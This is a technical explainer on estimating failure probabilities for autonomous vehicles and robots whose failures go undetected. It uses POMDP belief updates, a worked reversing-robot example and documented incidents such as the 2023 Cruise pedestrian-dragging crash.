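# Verifying the safety of autonomous systems when failures are not directly observed

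## What it means for a failure to go unseen

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless taxi or a warehouse robot, that chooses its own actions from sensor readings without a person approving each one. Safety verification means estimating how likely such a system is to cause harm, usually before it goes into service and again while it runs. For a driverless car, engineers often do this by driving or simulating the car, counting the recorded crashes, and dividing by the distance or the number of runs. This method assumes that every crash is recorded, but some are missed because the sensors do not cover the place where the harm happens or because the software misclassifies the sensor data.

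A hidden failure is an unsafe outcome that the system's observations do not reveal with certainty. The observations often contain some evidence, such as a jolt or a slipping wheel, that can raise or lower the probability that a failure has occurred. Verification relies on these probabilities because the failures cannot simply be counted.

### Rare failures and hidden failures

A test record can show no failures because failures are rare and the tests were too few or too short for one to occur. It can also show none because failures are hidden, in which case they may have happened during the tests, perhaps several times, without being detected.

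When failures are rare, engineers can run more tests or choose better ones. *Backward Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Yildiz, Yel and colleagues, 2026) explains why plain simulation seldom reaches a collision. A simulation that runs forward from an ordinary starting point reaches one only through a chain of events. The probabilities of those events multiply, so the chance of following a particular chain shrinks exponentially as the chain gets longer. The paper's method starts from the collision and searches backward for what could have led to it.

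More driving does not reveal failures that go unrecorded. If one trip in 1,000 ends in harm and the car's software registers a quarter of these cases, the record after ten million trips will show a rate close to one in 4,000, with a narrow margin of error that excludes the true rate. When failures are rare but recorded, the verifier at least knows that there is little data.

A hidden failure also differs from a hidden hazard. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a car approaching an intersection with its view of pedestrians blocked. It uses the term "latent risk" for the danger from people the car cannot yet detect, and estimates this risk by simulating many approaches and taking the share that end without a collision. This works because the simulator registers any impact, even though the pedestrian is out of view beforehand. Hidden failures can't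 be counted this way because the failures themselves are not directly observed.

### Documented cases

Whether a failure is hidden depends on who is looking. The system's software may have no variable that records the harm. The operator, meaning the company or person in charge of the machine, can also learn of it from remote staff, a call from the police or a dented bumper. The verifier, who has to estimate the risk, mostly works from the operator's records. A regulator is often in the same position as the verifier.

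On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco. A human driver in a Nissan in the next lane had hit her first, and the impact threw her in front of the Cruise car. Cruise commissioned an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent as an appendix, and filed both with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the timelines of the two documents.

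The car's software had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute. Within a second of the Nissan's impact, the tracking became intermittent, and the last correct classification came 0.3 seconds before the car hit her. At that point the lidar, the laser sensors that fed the collision detector, had only her raised leg in view. Exponent found that the detector registered a collision. The detector located the point of contact from the most recent tracking data, which placed the pedestrian beside the car, so it classed a frontal impact as a side impact.

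The software chose its response based on that label. It would have commanded an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but for a side impact it commanded a stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map led the software to reject the position. So 1.83 seconds after first contact, the car moved off again with the woman underneath it, reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a left-side camera the whole time, but the software detected the legs only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which triggered a degraded state, a fallback mode for malfunctions. It came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. Koopman notes that without this fallback, the dragging might have continued for up to 100 feet.

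In those few seconds, the software registered one failure under the wrong label and another only as wheel slip. The dragging was a hidden failure in the sense defined above, even though camera images of it existed. Any mathematical treatment therefore has to define the observation as whatever reaches the decision rule after all the processing, not as what the cameras record.

The operator learned what had happened piece by piece. Remote assistance contractors in Arizona had the car's video and audio within five seconds. According to a Cruise interviewer's notes, one of them saw the pedestrian land on the hood and heard the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Koopman infers that the remote team seemed to know of the dragging almost at once. Quinn Emanuel was more cautious, since neither contractor gave its lawyers an interview. Apart from one contractor's photographs and videos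 from the scene, the firm knew of no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee understood what had happened that night. Either way, the information did not reach Cruise's communications staff, who at 12:16 a.m. were drafting a statement that the car had stopped completely right after the impact. The first company-wide message about the dragging went out at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash.

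Regulators got a clear account even later. On 3 October, Cruise played them a video without mentioning the dragging, and connection problems probably disrupted the video in three of that day's meetings. Cruise employees told Quinn Emanuel that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, received the full video within hours. But the company's written reports to the agency left out the dragging, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report, according to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*. A failure rate computed from those written reports would have included the collision but not the dragging.

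This failure was also rare. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the fault in its collision detector could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total, so by this estimate the most likely number of such collisions over that distance was zero.

A second San Francisco incident, on 8 May 2025, was not quite a hidden failure. The rider of an electric scooter ran into a stationary, empty Zoox robotaxi and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then began to move, without touching the rider. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which covers 270 vehicles, at speeds below half a metre per second the software could lose track of a person lying at certain spots next to the car, and the car could then drive off. Zoox also had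 a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff. Such a system can expose a failure that the main sensors miss, but the recall report gives no figure for how often it would do so after a soft contact at crawling speed.

In other cases, the verifier may miss a crash even though the people in the car know it happened. NHTSA spent a year and a half on a preliminary investigation of crashes in glare, dust and similar conditions involving Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. The system is in about 2.4 million cars. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect that its cameras' view had deteriorated, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla said that limits in its internal data and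 labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with the system engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

An autonomous car can also contribute to a crash without being hit. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes one from October 2025. A routing error sent a Waymo robotaxi onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it was not qualified to drive, and it stopped in the right lane. Four vehicles steered around it. The fifth, an SUV, collided with a pickup truck in the next lane, and the truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo reported the crash, so both the operator and the regulator knew about it. But nothing hit the robotaxi, and a detector that looks for impacts cannot detect such events. Yildiz and colleagues use this kind of event, a nearby collision that the car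 does not observe, as their example of a partially observable final state.

### States, observations and beliefs

To estimate the probability of unobserved events, the verifier needs a model of what happens in the world and a model of what the sensors report about it. The usual framework for combining them is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

A state s is the true condition of the system and its surroundings at one moment, including where the car and the pedestrian are and whether they are touching. At each time step, the system takes an action a, and the world moves from s to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), where T is the transition model. The new state then produces an observation o, which may be a raw sensor reading or an output of the perception software, with probability Z(o | s′), where Z is the observation model. "Markov" means that the next state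 depends only on the present state and the action.

Yildiz and colleagues also include in the definition a reward for each action in each state and a discount factor that makes early rewards count for more. Engineers need both to compute a good rule of behaviour, but the rewards are not used when assessing how safe an existing rule is.

The system never has the state itself to work with. It has a belief b, a probability distribution over states, in which b(s) is the probability of state s given all the actions and observations so far. A policy π is the rule by which the system chooses an action from its belief. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the belief b into a new belief b′:

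b′(s′) = Z(o | s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum is the predicted probability of reaching s′, added up over all the states that the old belief allowed. The factor Z weights this prediction by how likely reading o is in state s′. The denominator P(o | b, a) is the numerator summed over all possible s′, and it equals the probability of receiving reading o. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

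Under this formula, a state left out of the model has probability zero whatever is observed. The verifier therefore has to include the unsafe states in the model, even those for which the system's own software has no category. In the simplest case, which the later example follows, the system and the verifier use the same model and so compute the same belief.

### The failure flag and the quantity sought

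A belief describes the system's present state, but the verifier also wants to know whether a failure has occurred at any point so far. If every failure ended the run, as a disabling crash does, the verifier could tell from the final state. After an unseen failure, however, the system keeps running. For example, a robot might clip the leg of a shelf, keep driving and be standing in an empty aisle a minute later. Its position, speed and surroundings are then the same as after a harmless trip, and in a Markov model the state contains only these. A verifier who added up the probability of the unsafe states at the end of the run would therefore miss every failure after which the system had returned to a safe state.

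The remedy is to add a mark to the state. The failure flag f starts at 0, switches to 1 when the system enters an unsafe state, and stays at 1 from then on:

fₜ₊₁ = 1 if fₜ = 1 or sₜ₊₁ is unsafe; otherwise fₜ₊₁ = 0

The pair (s, f) is again a Markov state. The enlarged model has at most twice as many states as the old one, and the Bayes update applies to it unchanged. The belief in failure is the sum of b(s, 1) over all s, which is the total probability that the flag is 1.

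When a failure is fully hidden, the sensor readings depend only on s and contain no direct information about f. The belief that a failure has occurred can still change with new readings, because they are evidence about which states the system has passed through. For example, a long series of readings typical of open space makes it unlikely that the robot was ever close enough to anything to hit it.

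Fault monitoring in vehicles uses a similar device, a latch, which stays on once triggered. Cruise's definition, quoted by Exponent, describes a degraded state as "the presence of one or more latched failures". A latch switches on only when a monitor detects a malfunction, whereas the failure flag is part of the true state and switches to 1 whether or not anything detects the failure.

The last ingredient is the horizon H, the number of time steps over which the verifier counts failures. The quantity sought is

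P(f_H = 1 | b₀, π)

the probability that the flag stands at 1 after H steps, when the system starts from belief b₀ and follows policy π. Because the flag never returns to 0, this equals the probability of at least one failure within the H steps. It can only grow or stay level as H increases, so a figure without a horizon means little.

This probability is a forecast made before any readings arrive, and it averages over all the readings that might come. It differs from the belief in failure, which depends on the readings that arrived in one particular run. If the model is right, the forecast equals the average belief in failure at step H over all possible runs, weighted by their probabilities.

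### A reversing robot

A small example contains all of these parts. A robot reverses through a storeroom with one proximity sensor at the back. The true state is clear when nothing is close behind the robot, near when something is, and struck when the robot has hit something at any time during the run. The robot can go or wait. Waiting leaves the state unchanged, while going changes it with the probabilities in the table. The table also gives the chance that the sensor beeps in each state.

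| True state | Going leads to clear | Going leads to near | Going leads to struck | Sensor beeps in this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| near | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| struck | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The system cannot leave struck, so this state also serves as the failure flag. The failure is hidden because the sensor beeps exactly as often in struck as in clear, as the last column shows. For example, the robot may have knocked the object over, leaving it below the sensor's field of view. The policy waits if the belief in near exceeds 0.5 and goes otherwise, with no rule for struck.

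The robot starts in clear, with a belief of 1 in that state, and goes. Before any reading arrives, the prediction is 0.9 for clear and 0.1 for near. It is 0 for struck, because the robot can reach that state only from near, which takes at least two steps. The sensor then beeps. Multiplying each prediction by the chance of a beep in that state gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for clear and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for near. These add up to 0.17, the probability of a beep at this step. Dividing each product by this total gives the new belief, 0.53 for clear and 0.47 for near.

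The robot's sensor beeps with probability 0.8 when an obstacle is near and 0.1 when the way is clear. It has just beeped, but obstacles were unlikely to begin with, so the probability that one is near is only 0.47. Since this does not exceed 0.5, the robot keeps moving. If there is an obstacle behind it, the next move hits it with probability 0.2, and after a hit the sensor stays silent with probability 0.9.

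### The order of the tasks

The verifier first needs the transition and observation models, because it calculates every later probability from them. The table gives these models for the robot, but engineers have to estimate them from data for a real car. The verifier then identifies the beliefs under which a failure has probably happened. Yildiz and colleagues do not need this step in the method they tested because they assume that failures are visible. They only outline how to proceed without that assumption.

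The search then runs backward from each suspicious belief to the earlier beliefs, actions and readings that could have led to it. The Cruise collision shows why these earlier moments matter. Koopman points out that the car would have avoided the pedestrian altogether if it had started to brake 0.78 seconds before the impact, as she entered its lane, whereas Exponent wrote in its summary that the collision may not have been avoidable. A backward search can identify the situations that still have an appreciable chance of leading to the failure under the given policy, though it cannot settle a dispute over stopping distances.

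Sampling finds some paths to failure and misses others, so the verifier also needs exact calculations where the model is small enough, and guaranteed lower and upper bounds where it is not. The verifier must then combine the results into one failure probability without counting any run twice, and check it against simulations, which record the true state, and operating data, which usually do not. The probability should not be used to trigger a warning to a driver or guide the retraining of the policy until it has passed these checks.

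## Building the transition and observation models

The table for the reversing robot gives every probability in advance. For a real machine, engineers have to estimate these numbers, mostly by counting. If their records show the true state at every step, they estimate a transition probability as the share of cases in which action a in state s led to state s′:

T(s′ | s, a) ≈ N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

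Here N(s, a) is the number of times the system took action a in state s, and N(s, a, s′) is the number of those times in which s′ came next. The observation model Z(o | s) comes from the same records and is roughly the number of times reading o arrived in state s, divided by the total number of readings in that state. The arithmetic is easy, but determining the true state and collecting enough cases of the states that matter for safety are much harder.

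### Counting in logs, tests and simulations

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, counted transitions in logs of human driving. They described each moment by whether the car was at an intersection, whether it was going faster than 15 metres per second and whether it was braking. This gives eight states and 56 possible transitions between them. Cars driving fast through an intersection without braking reached the open road still driving fast 2,599 times. They began to brake while still fast and inside the intersection only twice, so the estimate for a transition that matters for safety is based on two events. Because the logs record human driving, the counts apply to an autonomous car only if it behaves similarly and other drivers treat it as they would treat a human driver.

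Engineers can also run tests in each situation they expect. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) does this for a warehouse vehicle. Four yes-or-no questions (is it passing a door, is there an obstacle, a person, another vehicle?) define 16 situations, and engineers use the tests to estimate the probability of moving from each situation to another or to a failure. In the worked example, the chance of failing in one step is 0.01 when nothing is around and 0.076 when another vehicle is present. Over fewer than ten steps, the chance of failing rises to 20% and 44%, respectively. The example assumes that the tests never produced the four situations with an obstacle in the path at a door, so the model omits them. Proma and colleagues call this a key limitation, because a rare but dangerous situation can be left out in the same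 way.

A simulator stores the true state at every step, so its data is already labeled. Yildiz and colleagues used such data to build both models for a car turning left at a four-way intersection. They divided the area around the car into 12 boxes. The state consists of the box each car is in, the other car's speed (slow, moderate or fast) and its intention (left, right or straight on). If both cars can be in any box, there are 12 × 12 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 states. The turning car can accelerate, coast or brake, choosing every tenth of a second based on noisy readings about the other car. When several other cars are nearby, the system runs a separate POMDP for each and takes the safest action.

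The transition and observation models are the frequencies observed in 100,000 scenarios simulated in Carlo, a lightweight driving simulator. With three actions, there are 3,888 combinations of state and action, so the average combination probably had plenty of data. But cars approach an intersection far more often than they collide in it, so the combinations that lead to collisions may have had much less. The paper doesn't report the number of collisions.

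The observation model needs particular care because counting simulated readings only recovers the noise that engineers programmed into the simulated sensor. That noise describes a real sensor only if someone has measured the real sensor first. This limitation matters less for the method that Yildiz and colleagues tested, which assumes that the car detects a collision. For a hidden failure, the verifier needs to know what readings the sensors produce after the collision, and a simulator can provide these only if its programmers already knew them.

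### Measuring perception errors

To model a real perception component, engineers run it on images whose true states they know and tabulate the results in a confusion matrix, which has a row for each true state and a column for each output. Dividing each row by its total turns the matrix into an observation model.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, built an observation matrix for a simulated wheeled robot that stands in for an airplane on a taxiway. A neural network estimates from a camera image how far the robot is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. Five bands of distance and three of heading make 15 states. The researchers collected 5,500 images and kept 825 (15%) for testing, or 55 per state if they are evenly spread. The 15 states cover only the safe range, so the matrix has no row for a robot that has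 left the taxiway. Their model doesn't need that row because it ends the run at that point, but it is the row a verifier most needs for a system that carries on after an unnoticed failure.

Measuring each kind of error separately and multiplying the probabilities can also be misleading, because errors can occur together. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues) gives the example of an underwater vehicle whose sonar image is blurred by murky water. The detector may then miss an obstacle or report a nonexistent one, and its distance estimate is probably meaningless too. If two errors each have a probability of 1% and always occur together, the probability of both is 1%, but multiplying gives 0.01%. Weather similarly affects the error probabilities throughout a matrix, which is why *Scenario-based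 Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses a separate perception model for each environmental condition.

### Fitting the models without labels

Often the records contain only actions and readings. Engineers can then fit a hidden Markov model, whose states have to be inferred from the readings. They choose the number of states and guess initial values for all the probabilities. The standard algorithm, Baum–Welch, uses these values to compute how probable each state was at every moment in the record, given the full sequence of readings. It then counts as before, but with fractions, so a moment when the state was 70% likely to be near adds 0.7 to the count for near. The counts give new probabilities, and the algorithm repeats both steps until the probabilities barely change. Each round makes the recorded readings at least as probable under the model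 as before, though the result can depend on the initial guess.

This works poorly for hidden failures. The reversing robot's sensor beeps equally often in clear and in struck, so telling the two apart takes a long record rather than a single reading. A robot in clear keeps meeting new obstacles, which make its sensor beep in bursts, whereas after a strike the beeps stay at one in ten. The algorithm might therefore find a state with few beeps that the robot never leaves. But the readings don't show whether this state is a collision or an empty part of the storeroom, so someone has to check at least a few cases.

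### Too few readings from failures

Suppose engineers run the robot 1,000 times for two steps each and somehow record the true state. The policy goes on both steps. The table shows the data the engineers can expect to collect, and its last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the chance of a beep.

| True state | Readings | Beeps | Interval for the chance of a beep |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 1,760 | 176 | 8.7% to 11.5% |
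| near | 220 | 176 | 74% to 85% |
| struck | 20 | 2 | 1% to 32% |

Only 1% of the readings come from the struck state, and its interval is by far the widest. Most real systems fail much less often than this robot, so their records may contain no such readings. The same shortage affects runtime monitors that learn to predict risk directly from past failures.

Staged tests are the most direct remedy. To estimate the chance of a beep in the struck state to within about five percentage points, engineers need roughly 140 strikes. Getting that many would take about 7,000 ordinary two-step runs, but only 700 moves if the engineers start the robot near an object. They can also use those moves to estimate how often a move from the near state ends in a strike. Staging does not distort the observation model, because Z(o | s) describes the readings once the system is in state s, however it got there.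 But the staged strikes must resemble real ones, since a robot that pushes over an upright cardboard box in a test may get different readings from one that clips a shelf leg. Engineers also can't use staged strikes to estimate how often the robot comes near objects in normal use.

Engineers can label ordinary runs using sensors fitted only for testing, such as a pressure strip on the bumper or cameras on the ceiling. These sensors capture failures that nobody thought of staging, but they don't make those failures any more frequent. The robot's software must not receive their readings, because if the policy could react to them, the test results might not apply to the robot without those sensors. A pressure strip would also miss a crash like the one behind the stationary Waymo.

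People can also label recordings afterwards. In the Cruise case, reviewers could see in the camera images what the software had failed to classify. If reviewers look only at robot runs that ended with a beep, they will find about 2 of the 20 strikes in the table and conclude that the sensor always beeps after a strike. They need a random sample of all runs, including those without a beep, which takes many hours to view when failures are rare. Some harm will not be visible in the recordings either.

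When none of this yields a reliable number, the verifier can use a range. Popov and colleagues used one for the rate at which hazards turn into accidents, which they say might be impossible to measure accurately. They ran their model with different values to see which ones affect safety most and at what point the risk becomes unacceptable. The chance of an accident over 9,100 hours exceeded 3% when the car's decision software failed at a rate of 10⁻⁵ in hazardous situations, and was well below 1% at a rate of 10⁻⁶. A range can show whether a staged test would be worth running, though it adds no information about the failure itself. In the robot example, the interval of 1% to 32% puts the belief in failure after two beeps between about 0.5% and 12%.

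### Bounding the perception error

Conformal prediction replaces the single output of a perception component with a set of possible states. Engineers set aside labelled examples not used in training. They score each example, with higher scores when the component gave the true state a lower probability, and choose a threshold that about 95% of the scores do not exceed. For a new image, the set contains every state whose score is no higher than the threshold. This set includes the true state with a probability of at least 95%.

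The guarantee needs no assumptions about how the neural network works, but it does assume that the examples and the new image are exchangeable. This means that every ordering of them is equally likely, as if they had all been drawn at random from the same pool. The threshold for a high guarantee also depends on only the few highest scores. With the 825 images that Scarbro and colleagues set aside to choose the threshold, the standard threshold for 95% is the 785th lowest score, while for 99.5% it is the 822nd, with only three scores above it.

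Scarbro and colleagues used these sets to restrict the taxiing robot to actions that a safety filter allows for every state in the set. They computed the results for runs of up to 30 steps with a model checker, a program that calculates probabilities directly from a Markov model instead of simulating runs. The robot was generally less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far than with a filter that used only the network's single best guess. Raising the guarantee from 95% to 99% or 99.5% lowered the failure probability further, but it also enlarged the sets, and the robot more often got stuck because no action was safe for every state in the set. At 95%, the robot was unlikely to get stuck and more likely to complete its run than with the simpler filter.

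The filter can undermine the guarantee. Scarbro and colleagues collected their first examples from a robot that acted at random. Once the filter restricts its actions, the robot visits different positions and takes different images, so the first examples no longer represent what it encounters. They suggest collecting new examples with the filter on and repeating the procedure, but leave this to future work.

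The 95% is an average over all readings, which is a further problem for hidden failures. Only 1% of the robot's readings in the table come from the struck state, so a method could leave that state out of every set and its sets would still contain the true state up to 99% of the time. Engineers can avoid this by choosing a separate threshold for each state, but they again need enough examples of failure to do so.

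Conservative perception models give each error probability a range rather than a single value. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) starts from labelled data and accounts for two kinds of uncertainty. The first comes from the limited number of examples, and the paper uses confidence intervals to account for it. The second comes from dividing continuous quantities into discrete states. For example, if one state covers distances from 10 to 20 metres, a detector may find an obstacle 90% of the time on average across that range but only 80% of the time at 20 metres. The paper estimates how detection varies within each state using logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a probability that changes gradually.

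The result is an interval Markov decision process, where each transition probability can take any value in its range. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the lowest safety probability this model allows is no higher than the real system's. They tested the method on automatic emergency braking, first with an artificial detector and then with the object detector YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA. The models gave conservative safety estimates in these tests, while simpler models did not. The method requires each range to be either exactly zero or entirely above zero, so if an error never appeared in the data, the engineers have to decide whether it is impossible or just rare.

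These ranges hold for the conditions in which the engineers collected the data. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, check whether the ranges still hold in a new environment. They collect new data there, use Bayes' rule to estimate the error probabilities, and compute the chance that these lie within the old ranges. The resulting guarantee is that, with a certain confidence, the system is safe in the new environment with at least a certain probability. Wider ranges raise the confidence but lower the guaranteed probability of safety. In tests on an artificial navigation task and a simulated car that estimates its position from images, the check reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones. It still needs new data with known true states, so labelling failures remains difficult.

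### What each model controls

The robot can hit the object within two steps only if it first moves from clear to near, with probability 0.1, and then hits the object from there, with probability 0.2. It goes on both steps whatever the first reading is, because its belief that it is near is 0.47 after a beep and 0.02 after silence. The sensor therefore doesn't affect the probability of failure over two steps, which is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, or would be 4% if the chance of a hit from near were 0.4.

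The observation model affects the belief in failure. After one beep and a second move, but before the second reading, the probabilities are 0.712 for clear, 0.194 for near and 0.094 for struck. If the sensor beeps again, multiplying each by the chance of a beep in that state gives 0.071, 0.155 and 0.009. These add up to 0.236, so the probability of struck falls from 0.094 to 0.04.

Now suppose the sensor beeps in the struck state with probability 0.9 instead of 0.1, perhaps because the object stays upright against the robot. The last product rises from 0.009 to 0.085 and the total to 0.311, so the belief in failure after two beeps is 27%. The failure probability over two steps is still 2% because the sensor doesn't affect how many robots hit something, but its readings are now better evidence of which ones did.

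From the third step on, the sensor changes the risk too, because the policy now reacts to it. After two beeps, the belief in near is 0.66 with the original sensor, so the robot waits, but 0.499 with the changed sensor, just below the limit, so the robot goes. The changed sensor is better at revealing strikes, but it raises the failure probability over three steps from 3.9% to 4.4%, because the second beep may now mean that the strike has already happened, and the policy has no rule for this case.

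This result assumes that the robot's software uses the new probabilities. If the sensor changed but the software kept the old table, the robot would still wait after two beeps and the risk would stay at 3.9%. When the software's table differs from the measured probabilities, the verifier has to use the table to work out what the robot will do and the measured probabilities to work out what will happen.

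### How the models go wrong

Sometimes the states are too coarse. Yildiz and colleagues start their search from states in which both cars are in box 9 and treat these as collisions, although two cars may be able to share a box without touching. In the robot example, "near" might cover everything from 5 to 50 centimetres. A robot that has just come from "clear" would usually be further from the object than one that has already been in "near" for a step, and less likely to hit it. Engineers can test for this by comparing the two groups in the data. If 10% of the first group and 40% of the second hit something on the next move, the present state is not enough to predict the next one, and engineers need to split "near".

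A confusion matrix can also be right on average and still misstate the probability of repeated errors, because the cause of an error can persist, as dirt on a lens does. The usual observation model treats errors at different steps as independent, and Peper and colleagues treat the conditions that cause perception errors the same way. The robot's sensor is silent in near with probability 0.2, so the model gives two silences in a row a probability of 0.04. If all these silences come from a sensor that is blocked for the whole run, the true probability is 0.2, five times as high. To check for persistence, engineers can compare how often an error follows another error with how often errors occur overall. If the two rates differ, they can add the condition of the sensor to the state. Popov and colleagues do something similar by giving each overlooked hazard a duration. The average duration is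 0.8 seconds in fast driving on the open road, which would be eight consecutive readings in the intersection study.

The simulator may also be unable to produce the failure at all. If it ends every run at the first contact, it will never show a car moving off again with a pedestrian underneath, and the estimated probability of dragging will be zero however many runs are done. Simulators learned from data can have such gaps even if nobody chose them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that a physics simulator may come with stated conditions under which it is valid, whereas the validity of a learned one depends on its training data and how well it generalises. A learned simulator's errors can also accumulate over a long run.

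Engineers can find such gaps by setting up a known failure in the simulator and checking that the run continues, the failure flag switches to 1 and the sensors produce plausible readings. They can also take the actions and readings from a real incident and compute their probability under the finished model. If that probability is zero, or far lower than for ordinary records of the same length, the model is probably missing a state or a transition.

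## Identifying the situations in which a hidden failure is likely

A backward search needs a belief to start from, and choosing one is easy if the system notices every failure. Yildiz and colleagues assume that the undesired final state is fully observable, so their search starts from a collapsed belief, which puts all its probability on that state. They consider this assumption reasonable because in most robotic applications a failure such as a crash is "robustly detectable".

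Both experiments rely on this assumption. In one, an agent crosses a 64-cell grid and observes its position correctly 90% of the time. Any cell with a reward or penalty ends the run, and the agent then knows its position for certain. In the intersection study, the search starts from several collision states (at most nine) that differ only in the other car's speed and intention, and it treats each as known for certain.

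Appendix B of the paper briefly relaxes the assumption. It proposes using the transition and observation models to identify a small set of final beliefs that represent likely failures, then running a separate backward search from each, possibly in parallel. The algorithm needs no change because it can start from any belief. However, the paper reports no experiments on this extension and gives no procedure for choosing the final beliefs or deciding how many are enough.

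### Why the search cannot start from certainty

The reversing robot can receive four sequences of readings in two steps. Since it always goes on both steps, each sequence corresponds to one history.

| First reading | Second reading | Probability of the history | Belief in failure | Contribution to risk | Share of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| quiet | quiet | 0.6861 | 0.5% | 0.0036 | 18% |
| quiet | beep | 0.1439 | 0.3% | 0.0004 | 2% |
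| beep | quiet | 0.1299 | 11.1% | 0.0144 | 72% |
| beep | beep | 0.0401 | 4.0% | 0.0016 | 8% |

Each history's contribution is its probability multiplied by the belief in failure at its end. The four contributions add up to the 2% failure probability from the previous section.

The robot's highest belief in failure is 11.1%. Longer runs can raise it, but never to 100%, because a robot that may be in clear or near before a step may still be in one of those states afterwards, and both readings are possible in both states. The robot can therefore be certain of a strike only if it was already certain one step earlier. A backward search from the collapsed belief would find only robots that had already hit something, however many steps it went back, so it would miss the entire 2%.

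A partly reliable detector makes such a search possible but misleading. Suppose the robot has a contact switch that fires in a quarter of strikes and never at any other time. When it fires, the belief assigns probability 1 to a strike, and searching backward from that belief correctly finds situations in which the robot was near an object. But the search covers only the strikes that trigger the switch, which happen in 0.5% of runs. Strikes that don't trigger it happen in another 1.5% of runs and still end in uncertain beliefs.

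The verifier also cannot make up an uncertain belief, such as 90% struck and 10% clear. The robot can never hold this belief, because if it may have been in clear before its last move, it may now be near something, and neither reading rules that out. The search might still return a predecessor, because Yildiz and colleagues compute predecessors by minimising the mismatch between the updated belief and the target, which gives the closest one when no exact predecessor exists. The verifier can avoid this problem by taking candidates from histories that the system can go through.

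### Setting a threshold on the belief in failure

The robot's model is small enough that the verifier can compute the belief after every history and keep the histories for which the belief in failure exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 10%, only beep-quiet remains, and it covers 72% of the risk. With a threshold of 12%, none would remain. Beep-quiet is a plausible warning sign because a robot that comes near an object and knocks it over will often hear a beep and then silence.

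The 10% threshold misses the quiet histories. The belief in failure after quiet-quiet is only 0.5%, but 69% of all runs end this way, so these runs account for 18% of the strikes. Runs that end in beep-beep account for less than half as many strikes, although the belief in failure after beep-beep is nearly eight times as high.

Histories that show little sign of failure can matter even more in a system that rarely fails. Suppose that, out of a million trips, 100 end with an estimated 10% probability that the trip failed, and the other 999,900 end with an estimated probability of one in 100,000. Each group then contains about ten failures. A verifier who examines only the 100 suspicious trips will miss about half the failures, and none of the missed trips looks unusual on its own.

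A threshold also gives only a weak bound on the risk it leaves out. If every history outside the set has a belief in failure of at most 10%, the missed risk is at most 10% of the total probability of those histories. For the robot, this bound is 0.87 × 0.10 = 8.7%, more than four times the total risk. To guarantee a missed risk below 0.1% this way, the verifier would need a threshold of about 0.1%, which all four histories exceed.

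Ranking histories by their contribution to the risk is better than ranking them by belief in failure. The two histories with the largest contributions, beep-quiet and quiet-quiet, cover 90% of the risk, whereas the two with the highest belief in failure, beep-quiet and beep-beep, cover 80%. Both pairs require the same number of backward searches.

If the robot never beeps, the estimated probability that it has hit something passes 50% at the 33rd reading, because a robot that had hit nothing would probably have come near an object and beeped by then. But only about three runs in 1,000 stay silent that long. In the others, the verifier has to deal with strikes for which the readings provide little evidence.

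Listing every history soon becomes impractical. Twenty readings, each with two possible values, give more than a million sequences, and a real sensor can report far more than two values. The verifier needs a way to find the important histories without computing all the others.

### Replaying simulated failures

A simulator can provide these histories because it records the true state. The verifier runs the system under its policy and keeps the runs in which the failure flag is 1 at the horizon. They then feed only the actions and readings from these runs through the system's own belief update, starting from the initial belief. The belief at the end of each replay is a candidate final belief.

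The replay is essential because the candidate has to be what the system would have believed on the same evidence. If the verifier started the search from the true final state of the simulated run, they would return to the collapsed belief and its useless predecessors.

This procedure automatically favours histories that contribute most to the risk. By Bayes' rule, the share of failure runs that follow a history h is

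P(h | failure) = P(h) · P(failure | h) / P(failure)

The numerator is the history's contribution from the table. For beep-quiet, 0.0144 / 0.02 = 72%, so about 72% of simulated strikes will have this history. Quiet histories also appear in proportion to the number of hidden failures they contain, even when the belief in failure is low at the end. In 1,000 two-step runs, the robot hits something about 20 times. The chance that at least one of 20 strikes has the history quiet-quiet is 98%. The chance is 33% for quiet-beep, which accounts for only 2% of the risk.

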